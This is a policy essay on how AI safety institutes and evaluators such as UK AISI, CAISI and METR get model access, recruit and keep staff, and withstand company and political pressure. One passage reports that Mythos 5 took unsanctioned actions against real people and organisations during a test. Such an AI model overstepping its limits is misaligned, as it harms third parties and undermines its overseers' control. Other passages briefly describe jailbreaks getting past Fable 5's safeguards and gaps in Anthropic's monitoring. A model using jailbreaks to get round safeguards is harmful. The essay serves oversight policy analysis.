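Article 92 of the AI Act gives the EU AI Office the legal right to evaluate a general-purpose model when a company's documents don't show whether it is complying, or when the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. The office can request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including the source code. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU has postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems until December 2027 and August 2028, as Gardhouse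 and colleagues note, but this doesn't affect the office's powers over general-purpose models, which are already in force.

The Act covers any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so a request from the White House wouldn't cancel the right. But a model sold only to American customers may fall outside the Act, and the power is better suited to investigating a released model than to testing one before launch. An office also needs people who know what to look for to make much use of a right to inspect source code, and Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that governments have the expertise to govern AI agents well.

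### How UK AISI tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic gave UK AISI early checkpoints of Mythos 5 for open-ended cyber testing "at their discretion", so the institute chose the tests. Much of the testing used cyber ranges, simulated computer networks with planted weaknesses. An AI agent starts inside the network and has to reach a goal, such as taking control of a particular machine. The institute compared Mythos 5 with Mythos Preview, a restricted model that Anthropic had announced in April.

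| Range | What it simulates | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | a company network with weak security | finished in 6 of 10 attempts | about the same |
| Doing Life | a similar network with basic defences | never finished; got as far as step 21 of 23 | never finished; slightly more steps on average |
| Cooling Tower | an industrial control system | never finished; 2 of 7 milestones | finished in 3 of 10 attempts |

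The institute concluded that Mythos 5 could attack small, poorly defended company networks once it was inside them, but drew no strong conclusion about industrial systems. Its staff also tested Anthropic's cyber safeguards, the model's alignment and how easy the model's reasoning is to monitor. An evaluator without access to the model before launch couldn't have given Anthropic these results in time.

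It's less clear how long the institute had. Access to early checkpoints suggests it started well before the launch on 9 June, but an early checkpoint isn't quite the model customers get.

It is also hard to tell what Anthropic changed because of these tests. The company says outside testers' results contribute to its launch decisions, but it describes this only in general terms. The change to Fable 5 with the clearest public cause came after the launch. Researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, and the company had to suspend access for everyone, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

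*Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic then added a classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The government lifted its restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day (AI Safety Newsletter, *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*). So the best-documented fix followed another company's discovery and an enforceable government order.

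Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records a House of Lords debate on 16 June, while both models were offline, about whether Britain should have such a power. One peer said UK AISI had found ways round the safeguards before launch, including some that could draw out instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The peer wanted the institute to have statutory power to delay or prevent launches. The minister replied that the institute had tested both models, that the government had advised companies on how to protect themselves, and that sector regulators were best placed to handle the risks. She neither confirmed nor denied the claim about the safeguards.

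Even if the claim is true, it may be less damning than it sounds. Skilled testers can usually get around a model's safeguards, so the important questions are how much effort that takes and how much help the model then gives. SC Media reported that about 100,000 attempts in a public contest produced only two narrow jailbreaks and no universal ones. Anthropic described the tasks involved in the known jailbreaks as mostly simple.

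But the US government withdrew the model over a jailbreak three days after launch, which suggests that Anthropic was too confident. This is a fairly strong case for a power to delay launches, but the threshold would be difficult to write. A law that blocked any model with a known jailbreak would probably block every frontier model, so the institute would have to decide how hard a model must be to jailbreak and defend that judgement, perhaps in court. Its staff would need more time with the model and better records of their work than they need for informal testing.

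### What METR saw in Anthropic's records

UK AISI's results on Mythos 5 came from testing the model. METR, the non-profit evaluator, has also used material from inside Anthropic to review the company's claims. On 20 October 2026 it published a review of part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), in which the company argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July.

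METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of the company's safeguards or training. Limited capability offers less protection with each new model. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

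In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, METR used internal data to estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR found that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up, and that Anthropic's August report had understated the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster.

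Both reviews support giving evaluators company records as well as models, because testing Mythos 5 could not have shown how well Anthropic monitors its staff's use of it. The public also has to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement, but readers still can't check the reasoning. A government institute would face the same redactions, though it could brief ministers on secret material.

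METR also kept its access through the autumn better than UK AISI did. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 mentions testing by METR, an American non-profit, at a time when UK AISI, the largest government institute, couldn't get the model.

### Computing power as a research input

Access to a model is of little use without the computing power to run it many times. In UK AISI's test on The Last Ones, Mythos 5 succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 31% to 83% (a 95% confidence interval). Sixty successes in 100 attempts would have given a range of about 50% to 69%, a little over a third as wide, but would have taken ten times as much computing. With only 10 attempts per model, the institute could miss a substantial difference between two models.

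*The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production* (Baruffaldi and Gaessler, 2026) examines how much equipment matters to research by studying about a hundred fires, floods and other accidents that damaged laboratories in Europe and North America. It matches 244 heads of damaged laboratories with 244 similar scientists elsewhere and compares their publications using difference-in-differences.

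Scientists whose laboratories were damaged published 16% fewer papers, or 18% fewer when weighted by impact, and they hadn't recovered 20 years later. Scientists in the same departments whose laboratories escaped damage published as much as before, so general disruption probably doesn't explain the fall.

Scientists suffered lasting losses when they lost specialised equipment they had made themselves. One scientist's worst loss in a 2002 fire at the University of California, Santa Cruz, was a set of genetic strains that had taken 14 years to develop. Scientists who lost only generic equipment, which they could buy again, recovered within two years. This fits Waldinger's finding that bombed German departments eventually recovered.

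Baruffaldi and Gaessler describe the two kinds of equipment with a simple model:

K_g(t) = K_g0 e^(−θt)

dK_j/dt = i(t) K_g(t)

K_g is the generic equipment a scientist starts with, and it goes out of date at rate θ. K_j is the specialised equipment for topic j. It grows when the scientist spends a share i of working time building it, and faster when the generic equipment is better.

For an AI safety institute, K_g is mostly computing power, and K_j includes cyber ranges, sets of test questions and software such as Inspect. Suppose that an institute starts with 100 units of computing power that loses value at a rate of 0.5 a year, and that its staff spend 40% of their time building tests. These numbers are invented. After two years it has

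0.4 × 100 × (1 − e^(−1)) / 0.5 ≈ 51 units of specialised equipment.

If the government instead replaces the computers as they age to keep the institute at 100 units, the institute ends up with 0.4 × 100 × 2 = 80. A steady budget is therefore worth much more than a single large purchase.

Unlike laboratory equipment, an institute's software can be backed up, so a fire wouldn't destroy it, and colleagues elsewhere can copy it. But tests go out of date quickly. Anthropic no longer runs Cybench, a standard set of hacking tasks, because its scores no longer distinguish between new models. Doing Life, which no model had finished by June, will presumably become outdated too. Baruffaldi and Gaessler also found that scientists in older laboratories often recovered by changing topic, so losing outdated equipment isn't always bad.

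Institutes' computing budgets differ a lot. UK AISI advertises "substantial funding and computing resources", while CAISI's entire budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). An institute with that budget can run existing tests on a few models, but it would struggle to build new ranges and run each model on them hundreds of times.

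### Why access helps with recruitment

UK AISI also offers recruits "priority access to top models". In the earlier pay condition, this is part of v, the value a researcher puts on what the institute offers and a company doesn't. A university researcher could not have run the tests on Mythos 5, since Fable 5's classifiers would have blocked them. A researcher at Anthropic could have, but would rarely get the same access to competitors' unreleased models. The institute tested Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on the same hacking tasks, and such comparisons suit someone who wants to know how AI in general is changing.

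It is hard to say how many people join for this access, because the evidence is mostly the institute's own advertising, and METR offers similar access with higher pay. Some of the work must also stay secret, which puts off people who care about publishing. The biologists Stern studied gave up about a quarter of their pay for the freedom to publish.

An institute that recruits through access to models is also more likely to lose staff when access stops. A pay freeze would disappoint staff, but those who came to study unreleased models have no particular reason to stay without them. The interruption in September was probably too short to make people leave. A year-long one would lower v for most of the technical staff at once, and the best could easily move to a company or non-profit that still had the models.

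### Does dependence on goodwill soften findings?

An institute that needs a company's permission has a reason to go easy on that company. Adan and colleagues draw on the researcher Meredith Whittaker's argument that people who depend on industry's resources feel pressure to avoid findings that could jeopardize their future access, even if nobody censors them.

The incentive is easy to write down. Suppose that publishing a harsh finding does b worth of good, and that it carries a probability p of losing cooperation worth V to the institute. The institute is tempted to hold back if

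pV > b

If b is 10 and V is 200, a risk of just over 5% is enough. A legal right of access would lower p. An institute can also lower V by doing more work that doesn't require anyone's permission. Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend something similar, for different reasons. They want UK AISI to support the British testing industry and do more research on topics such as tracing AI agents' actions, so that it matters less if companies withhold models.

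The public record so far gives little sign that evaluators soften their findings to keep access. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 contains UK AISI's judgement that the model could attack poorly defended company networks. In August the institute published a report on Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during one of the institute's tests, which embarrassed both sides. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 four weeks later, but the White House's request explains this better than retaliation does. Anthropic and the institute have since worked together on the incident, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) came out alongside the institute's analysis. METR has also criticised Anthropic sharply while relying on it for data.

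This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the public cannot see when an institute has toned down or dropped a finding. When a peer asked about a jailbreak in the Lords debate, the minister stressed the institute's "great relationships with frontier developers". The institute's scientists did not say this, but they work for her government.

A better test would compare the institute's reports on open-weight models, which it can study without permission, with its reports on models from companies it depends on for access. If the reports on open-weight models were consistently blunter or quicker for similar results, that would suggest that this dependence affects its reporting.

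The more immediate pressure on CAISI may come from its own government. ABC News reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research and that officials had asked it to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the centre could alter or mute its findings to please the industry. A law guaranteeing access to models would not remove that pressure.

### Putting experts inside the companies

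On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham proposed four international "guardrails" for AI, including that independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks. The Prime Minister's Office did not say who the experts would be, what they could see or whether they would work inside the companies. UK AISI plans to publish proposed standards before the G20 group of large economies meets in Miami. Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027.

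Embedding experts in companies would be the most ambitious version of the idea. They could read incident reports as they came in, ask engineers what a test had left out, and see models that the company uses internally and never releases. Their presence would also help keep assessments current. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to a model or its software can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks. They suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality agreements.

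Outside AI, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant and rotates them so that they don't grow too close to the operators. Rotation would be harder for an AI safety institute. Two experts at each of five companies would take 10 of UK AISI's hundred or so technical staff, and they would have to be senior enough to notice what a company had left out. They would also work every day beside people who earn several times as much and whose employer might want to hire them. Brundage and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods for people moving between auditing and industry, which would protect the inspections but might put off applicants.

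Britain would probably have to start with Google DeepMind, which is based in London and already shares research with the institute. Burnham has spoken to the heads of DeepMind and Anthropic about the risks. But Anthropic and OpenAI are American, and the White House, which objected to Britain testing their models first, might well object to British officials working in their offices.

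## Secondments, fixed terms and moves to AI companies

When UK AISI hires an engineer without a competition, the post lasts at most two years. Other researchers come on secondment, a temporary posting in which they keep their job with their home employer. In The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), staff described their time at the institute as a "tour of duty". These temporary routes attract people who would never become career officials, but the institute must keep replacing them. Some will go on to work for the companies whose models they tested.

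### Five ways to work for an institute temporarily

| Route | Who pays | How long | Who owns the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-term post at UK AISI | the institute | usually 24 months | the Crown |
| Secondment into UK AISI | the home employer, often reimbursed | 12–24 months (2024) | the home employer, unless the agreement transfers it |
| US Intergovernmental Personnel Act | split by negotiation | up to 2 years, extendable to 4 | set by agreement |
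| NIST guest researcher | usually the home institution or a grant | varies, renewable | set by agreement |
| Industry 100 (UK) | the home employer | part-time, length varies | set by agreement |

Ownership of a secondee's work is an issue because British copyright law gives an employer the rights to what its staff write at work, and the home organisation is still the secondee's employer. If the secondment agreement doesn't cover this, a university could own an evaluation that its professor built at UK AISI.

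UK AISI has used both secondments and fixed-term posts from the start. Its first secondees included Divya Siddarth and Saffron Huang, founders of the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, who came in 2023 to develop tests of models' social effects, according to the Frontier AI Taskforce. In 2024 the institute advertised an engineering post as a fixed-term job, a loan for existing civil servants or a secondment, with a minimum commitment of 12 months at four days a week. It also suggested secondment to applicants who did not meet the nationality rules. It now has less need to do this because it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work. A later advertisement, *Cyber Security researcher*, set a minimum stay of 24 months.

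There is no public count of the institute's secondees, but they seem to be a small minority of its senior technical staff. All 15 people on the civil service regulator's list for April to September 2025 had 24-month appointments. If the institute made 30 such appointments a year and everyone stayed the full two years, about 60 people would hold one at any time, more than half of a technical staff of 100. This is a rough estimate, since some of the 15 may have been renewing earlier appointments. A job board recently labelled another AI Security Institute research post, *Research Scientist, Open Source Technical Safeguards*, "permanent", but one label is weak evidence that the policy has changed.

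The American Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow staff from universities, state governments and approved non-profits, but not from companies. The agency and the home institution negotiate who pays. The home institution can keep setting the salary, so a borrowed professor may earn more than the federal pay ceiling. The National Science Foundation uses the act heavily, and in 2013 its inspector general found that each borrowed scientist cost about $36,000 a year more than a federal employee would have. CAISI offers to collaborate with non-profits, but it isn't clear whether this includes loans under the act. Such loans would help it recruit people whose salaries exceed its pay ceiling.

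Guest researchers work in NIST's laboratories without becoming federal employees. NIST as a whole depends on them and other outside associates, and has about as many associates as staff. CAISI hasn't published how many it has. The EU's equivalent is the seconded national expert, usually a civil servant whose government keeps paying their salary while the European Commission adds an allowance. Secondments normally last no more than four years.

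Through Industry 100, companies lend specialists part-time to the National Cyber Security Centre, the part of GCHQ that protects British networks, and keep paying them. This works well in cybersecurity, where a bank and a telephone company face the same attackers and lose little by sharing what they know. It would work badly for UK AISI, because an engineer on loan from OpenAI would see Anthropic's unreleased models, and Anthropic would probably stop providing those models. An AI safety institute can borrow staff much more safely from universities and non-profits, though they have fewer people who have worked on frontier models.

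### How much time a short stay costs

Suppose that an institute keeps N researchers, who stay for T years on average. Once it has stopped growing, it must replace N/T of them every year. If a newcomer needs m years to become useful, the institute pays for mN/T years of learning a year, so the share of paid time that goes to learning is

m / T

For an institute of 100 researchers who need six months to learn the job:

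| Average stay | Replacements a year | Paid time spent learning |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50 | 25% |
| 4 years | 25 | 12.5% |
| 8 years | 12.5 | about 6% |

The last row is close to turnover in the British civil service as a whole, where about one person in eight left their department each year in the early 2020s. Lengthening stays from two years to four frees 12.5 researchers' worth of time, and going from four to eight frees only about six more, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding very short stays.

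The 25% is probably too low for an institute with two-year stays, because newcomers also take up their colleagues' time. If each one uses a fifth of an experienced colleague's time for the first six months, that takes up the time of another 5 researchers, bringing the total to 30%. People also spend part of their last months looking for a job. But someone who has just spent three years testing models at a company may need less than six months to learn the work.

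Short stays also limit institutional memory. If everybody leaves after exactly two years, the average researcher has been there for one, and nobody was present when the institute tested a model three years ago. A permanent core helps with this. If 30 of the 100 stay for ten years on average and the other 70 for two, the institute replaces 38 people a year and spends 19% of its time on learning. That saves only a modest amount of time, but 30 people would know why the old tests look as they do and which company promised what. UK AISI would have trouble building such a core from its current staff, since most people hired by exception need to win a competition to stay.

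### Why DARPA wants people to leave

The best case for planned turnover comes from the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funded the early internet. DARPA has about 100 programme managers, who usually serve three to five years. Each designs a research programme, picks the teams to carry it out, and can expand or stop their projects.

In *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2019), Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues argue that DARPA's strength lies in its flexible administration and the unusual discretion it gives its programme managers. Short terms help the agency recruit leading scientists and engineers who would refuse a career in government, and who arrive with recent knowledge of their field. They also push managers to achieve something within a few years. A manager's successor can end an old programme more easily because their own reputation is not tied to it.

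Part of this argument applies to AI safety institutes. Azoulay and colleagues think the model works best for mission-driven research on young technologies with a lot of room to improve, in areas that companies and universities currently serve badly. AI safety fits that description fairly well. Knowledge of the field also goes out of date quickly, which reduces the value of long experience.

But DARPA funds research and doesn't conduct it. When its programme managers leave, the laboratories they fund keep their staff, equipment and unwritten know-how. At UK AISI, the people who leave are the ones who built the cyber ranges and know how to get the best performance out of a model. A comparable loss for DARPA would be ending the contracts of half its laboratories every year.

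The paper also doesn't measure the effect of short terms. It draws on the history and organisation of DARPA and its imitators, and DARPA differs from other funders in so many ways that its success can't be credited to any single difference.

DARPA's model would suit the Alignment Project, the part of UK AISI that most resembles DARPA. A grant programme can keep running when its manager changes every three years, and a new manager may help by dropping weak projects. On the teams that test models, the institute should aim to keep staff for four years or more.

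### Who has left, and where they went

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI publishes the rate at which its staff leave, so most of the evidence is about senior staff. Of the six senior researchers UK AISI announced between September 2023 and February 2024, four have left and one, Jade Leung, has gone part-time. Nitarshan Rajkumar, its first AI researcher, left the civil service in August 2024, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute co-creator leaves civil service* (2024). Henry de Zoete is at least the institute's third director. He replaced an interim director who had taken over from Oliver Ilott, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*.

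This is high turnover at the top, but some of it was predictable, because two of the four, David Krueger and Yarin Gal, had university posts to return to. Senior departures are weak evidence of turnover among the other hundred or so technical staff, most of whom joined too recently to have finished a two-year term.

Most of the departing staff whose destinations are known did not go to AI companies. Irving and two colleagues started a non-profit. Leung took a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution, a policy research centre, as the Cabinet Office announced. Peter Wallich, a former adviser, is now at the Constellation Institute, according to GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government*. This may reflect which moves get noticed, since an engineer's move from a testing team to Google DeepMind doesn't usually make the news.

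Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the American institute, made the clearest move to a company on the American side when she left in February 2025 after a year and joined Anthropic. The Commerce Department has also tried to recruit from companies. In April 2026 it chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to lead CAISI, then replaced him with Chris Fall while Burns was still onboarding (Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). Fall, a former Energy Department official, resigned about three months later, and the head of NIST took over as acting director (MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*).

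Rishi Sunak, who founded UK AISI as Prime Minister, became a paid, part-time adviser to Anthropic in 2025 and said he would give the money to charity.

### Do future employers influence officials?

The revolving door is the movement of staff between a public body and the companies it examines. One worry is that officials who hope for a job at a company will go easy on it. A rival theory is that companies hire skilled people, so the best way to get an offer is to be good at finding faults.

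The best evidence for the worry comes from patents. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, many of whom later join the law firms that file patent applications. Each examiner handles applications from many firms, so the economists could compare how an examiner treated a future employer with how that examiner treated other firms, and with how other examiners treated the same employer. These comparisons rule out two innocent explanations for leniency towards a future employer, that the examiner was lenient to everyone or that the firm filed better applications.

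Patent examiners granted roughly 13 to 18% more patents to the firms that later hired them. They also favoured other firms they might have wanted to work for, and were most lenient when firms were hiring. The additional patents seem to have been of lower quality, since later inventors cited them less. Admiration for one firm's work wouldn't explain this whole pattern.

At the SEC, the stock market regulator, by contrast, lawyers who later joined firms that defend companies against the agency had, on the whole, been tougher than their colleagues. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues followed 336 lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. They measured toughness by the damages collected relative to investors' losses, whether criminal proceedings followed, and whether the SEC named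 the chief executive. They found some signs of the opposite among lawyers in the Washington office.

The two studies can be reconciled. A patent examiner decides mostly alone and in private, but a firm can see when the examiner is easy to deal with. A trial lawyer's work is public, and a law firm that needs someone to fight the SEC wants a person who has won. So the prospect of a job probably encourages rigour when employers can see and use an official's skill, and leniency when the official's favours are easier to see than the skill.

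Studies that follow careers without measuring decisions can't settle the argument. David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi used tens of thousands of online CVs in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (2014). They found that more regulators left for private jobs during booms, and that the better educated left soonest. Movement in both directions was higher when enforcement was intense. They think this fits badly with regulators trading leniency for jobs, and better with "regulatory schooling", in which regulators learn complicated rules and banks pay for that knowledge. But officials who expect to sell that knowledge have a reason to favour complicated rules.

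The figures for drug reviewers are striking but are even weaker evidence of bias. Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad (2016), in *Future Jobs of FDA's Haematology-Oncology Reviewers*, looked up 55 people who had reviewed cancer and blood drugs for the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Of the 26 who left, 15 went on to work or consult for the drug industry. Bien and Prasad didn't test whether those 15 had been more lenient, and experienced drug reviewers, like people who test frontier models, have few other places to work.

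An AI safety institute has features of both the patent office and the SEC. Companies want people who can break models, so a tester who finds a serious weakness demonstrates a valuable skill. Xander Davies, who leads UK AISI's red team, told The New York Times that his team took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot. He said companies try to fix what his team finds and report back. A harsh result delivered privately therefore helps the company and makes the tester look good.

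A harsh public result is less welcome to a company because it can drive away customers or delay a release. If job prospects bias anyone, the bias is more likely to affect how a report is worded, what gets published, or what ministers are told about whether a model is safe enough. Senior staff make most of these judgements, and they are also the people companies would most like to hire. The risk is greater at the EU AI Office, whose findings can lead to fines.

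The small number of AI companies strengthens testers' incentive to be lenient. A patent examiner who annoys one law firm can apply to hundreds of others, but a model tester who wants to stay in the field may have only about five large companies and a few non-profits to choose from. Teamwork reduces the risk, since one lenient person has less influence over a report with ten authors than over a patent. On balance, the evidence justifies safeguards but not refusing to hire people who might later join a company.

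### What the safeguards cost

The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 investors were discussing a valuation of $900 billion, 225 times as much before allowing for new shares. Hogarth called the choice to sell "expensive". According to a UK government register, he agreed other measures with the department's top official, and the department judged his remaining interests to be outside the institute's scope. He is still a partner in an investment firm, Plural.

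The FDA has a general rule that staff who must file financial disclosures can't hold shares in companies that depend heavily on its decisions. AI safety institutes should copy it, because a tester with a large shareholding in an AI company has a stronger reason to be lenient than one who vaguely hopes for a job there. American law reduces the cost of selling by letting federal employees who have to sell postpone the capital gains tax. Stock that a company has promised but not yet handed over is harder to deal with, because the recruit can't sell it.

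**Recusal.** An official who steps aside from a case can't influence it. US federal staff normally have to stay out of matters involving a former employer for a year, and out of matters affecting any company they are negotiating a job with. The second rule directly addresses the problem Tabakovic and Wollmann found, but it applies only once job talks begin, and an examiner can favor a possible future employer long before then.

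Recusal is hard on a small institute. Someone who leaves Anthropic for a two-year post would spend half of it unable to test Anthropic's models, which that person probably knows better than anyone else at the institute. The institute could shorten the recusal, or let the recruit design tests for all companies while someone else judges the results for Anthropic's models. The second option keeps more of the protection that recusal provides.

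Cooling-off periods restrict what people do after leaving government. When Sunak joined Anthropic, the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments (ACOBA), which then advised former ministers and senior officials, set out conditions in *Business appointment application* (2025). For two years after leaving office in July 2024, he was not to lobby the government for Anthropic, start any contact with it on the company's behalf, or advise on bids for government contracts. Those restrictions have now expired. The committee could only advise, and the government closed it in October 2025, passing officials' cases to the Civil Service Commission. The rules also cover less senior civil servants, but their own departments usually decide those cases.

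ACOBA noted that Sunak had been out of office for 14 months, which made his inside information less useful. Technical information about AI goes out of date even faster. A tester's knowledge of a rival's unreleased model is worth a lot for a few months and very little after a year, so a short ban would protect most of its value.

For one year after they leave, American law bars senior officials from contacting their old agency on behalf of someone else. The ban applies to staff whose basic pay is at least 86.5% of level II of the Executive Schedule, or about $197,220 in 2026. CAISI's maximum salary is $197,200, and that includes pay for local living costs, which doesn't count toward the threshold, so the ban doesn't cover even its best-paid technical staff. They are still permanently barred from representing a new employer on specific matters they handled themselves.

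In *Closing the Revolving Door*, Joseph Kalmenovitz, Siddharth Vij and Kairong Xiao found that federal salaries bunch just below the salary threshold. In the agencies with the strongest links to high-paying industries, about a third of the regulators affected gave up roughly 5% of their potential pay to stay under it. These regulators also issued fewer and less costly rules. So some officials will accept lower pay now for the sake of a future job, and a cooling-off period that starts at a certain salary can discourage good people from accepting promotion.

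A government can reduce this cost by paying people while they wait. Suppose 50 researchers leave an institute each year, 15 of them join companies it tests, and it pays those 15 for six months at £115,000 a year each. This would cost about £860,000, or 1.3% of the £66 million a year that the AI Security Institute has advertised as its funding. Without the payment, the rule would mostly deter the mid-career people whom the institute most needs, since few of them can go six months without a salary.

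A paid waiting period protects companies' secrets, but it does little to prevent leniency, because the job is still available six months later. Limiting how much any one person can decide would help more. An institute can write down what would count as a serious finding before it tests a model, have people who didn't run the test review the result, and record every change that senior staff make to a report.

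## How political decisions strengthen or dismantle an institute

An institute that can't match company pay depends on people who value its mission, and politicians can change or end that mission. The earlier condition for accepting a government job, w_g + v ≥ w_c, treats v, the value of the mission and the institute's other attractions, as certain. If the researcher thinks there is only a probability q that the mission will last, it becomes roughly

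w_g + qv ≥ w_c

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the institute offers $190,000, a company offers $250,000, and an applicant values the mission at $80,000 (v). If the applicant is sure the mission will survive, the institute's offer is worth $270,000 to them and they accept it. If they put the chance of survival (q) below 75%, they decline. An applicant with a v of $200,000 would decline only if q fell below 30%. Doubt about the mission therefore drives away less committed applicants first, and there are probably far more of them.

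Existing staff make a similar calculation, but unfinished projects and the trouble of a job search give them reasons to stay, so applications should fall before departures rise. The formula leaves out the risk of dismissal, which probably matters less here than for most civil servants, because a good AI researcher can find another job quickly.

In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government* (2021), Alexander Bolton, John de Figueiredo and David Lewis used the career records of millions of federal employees from 1988 to 2011 to study how changes of president affect staff. They assume that officials care about policy, influence and wages, and that an election can change policy and influence without changing wages. Senior career officials, who do not have to leave when the president changes, left more often after presidential elections. The effect was strongest at the start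 of a president's term and in agencies whose outlook differed from the president's. There were also signs that officials one level down stayed longer, apparently hoping for the vacant jobs. A large department can therefore fill some senior posts by promotion, but a two-year-old institute has few people to promote.

The effect may be limited to senior staff. Jörg Spenkuch, Edoardo Teso and Guo Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched federal personnel records to voter registrations and found no political cycle in departures from the career civil service as a whole. But procurement officers performed worse under a president of the other party, with cost overruns 8% above the average overrun. The economists suspect that lower morale was the reason. Few people in either study could have doubled their pay by leaving, so an AI safety institute would probably lose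 more staff after a political change.

### The American institute since 2024

The US AI Safety Institute made strong early hires but had weak legal protection, because Congress had never passed a law establishing it. In April 2024 the institute appointed Paul Christiano, who had also advised the British Taskforce, as head of AI safety, and Adam Russell as chief vision officer, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Committees in both chambers approved bills that year to establish the institute in law, and about 60 companies and other organisations, including OpenAI and Anthropic, urged Congress to act, but neither bill became law.

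Donald Trump repealed Joe Biden's executive order on AI on his first day back in office, in January 2025. Elizabeth Kelly, the director of the US AI Safety Institute, left in February, and the administration took none of the institute's staff to that month's AI summit in Paris. A week after the summit, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, and described the institute as gutted. The plan covered probationary staff, who were recently hired or promoted and have less protection against dismissal. GZERO Media pointed out that this made the institute especially vulnerable because it had existed only since 2023.

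Far fewer people were dismissed than early reports had suggested. In March NIST let go 73 probationary staff, 42 of them from its semiconductor programme and none of them technical staff, according to Axios (2025). However, the institute's researchers had spent at least two weeks expecting to lose their jobs, which gave them good reason to consider other offers. The department has not published how many resigned.

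In May 2025 the administration was considering a new name for the institute that kept the word "safety". An early draft of the announcement left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged, according to Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025). The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, dropped "safety" from the final name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and said that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards", as Mitchell reported. NIST (2025) confirmed in slides that the centre would stay within the agency.

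CAISI kept testing models after the change of name. In its AI Action Plan, published that July, the administration told CAISI to study leading Chinese models and, where appropriate, publish the results. In September the centre published an assessment of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers could still measure what models can do at CAISI, but those who had joined to help restrain American companies had less reason to stay.

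The White House proposed cutting $325 million from NIST's 2026 budget. Congress rejected most of the cut, and CAISI still gets $10 million a year. In October 2025 the Commerce Department laid off hundreds of people, including some at NIST, before a judge temporarily blocked the dismissals. The White House budget office counted about 600 layoffs and a department official about 440, according to another Axios *Scoop* (2025).

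### Who runs CAISI now

Collin Burns's appointment as director in April 2026 lasted a few days at most, and accounts of how it ended differ. MeriTalk cites a Washington Post report that the administration asked him to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. Mitchell's sources said that he was still being onboarded when the department chose someone else. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, wrote in a letter to Lutnick that Burns lost the job four days into his tenure, and that many people blame the administration's hostility to Anthropic (Khanna, 2026). Anthropic was in a legal fight with the government after refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

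The reason matters more than the exact number of days. If a quarrel with an AI company can disqualify its former staff, everyone who works there has to lower their estimate of q, however well qualified they are. Staff at other companies may wonder whether their company will be next.

The department then appointed Chris Fall, who resigned in July. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment was always meant to be temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Khanna's letter cites reports that the White House forced Fall out too. The centre still had no permanent director in early November. Its acting director, Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean at Purdue University, also runs all of NIST.

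Raman doesn't have sole control. In April Lutnick had invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy chief, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department.

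ABC News reported that some people expect the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. A test result also has more influence if the people who decide about a model's release hear it directly. But a young institute that loses three senior officials to another office loses some of the people who would hire and train the next researchers.

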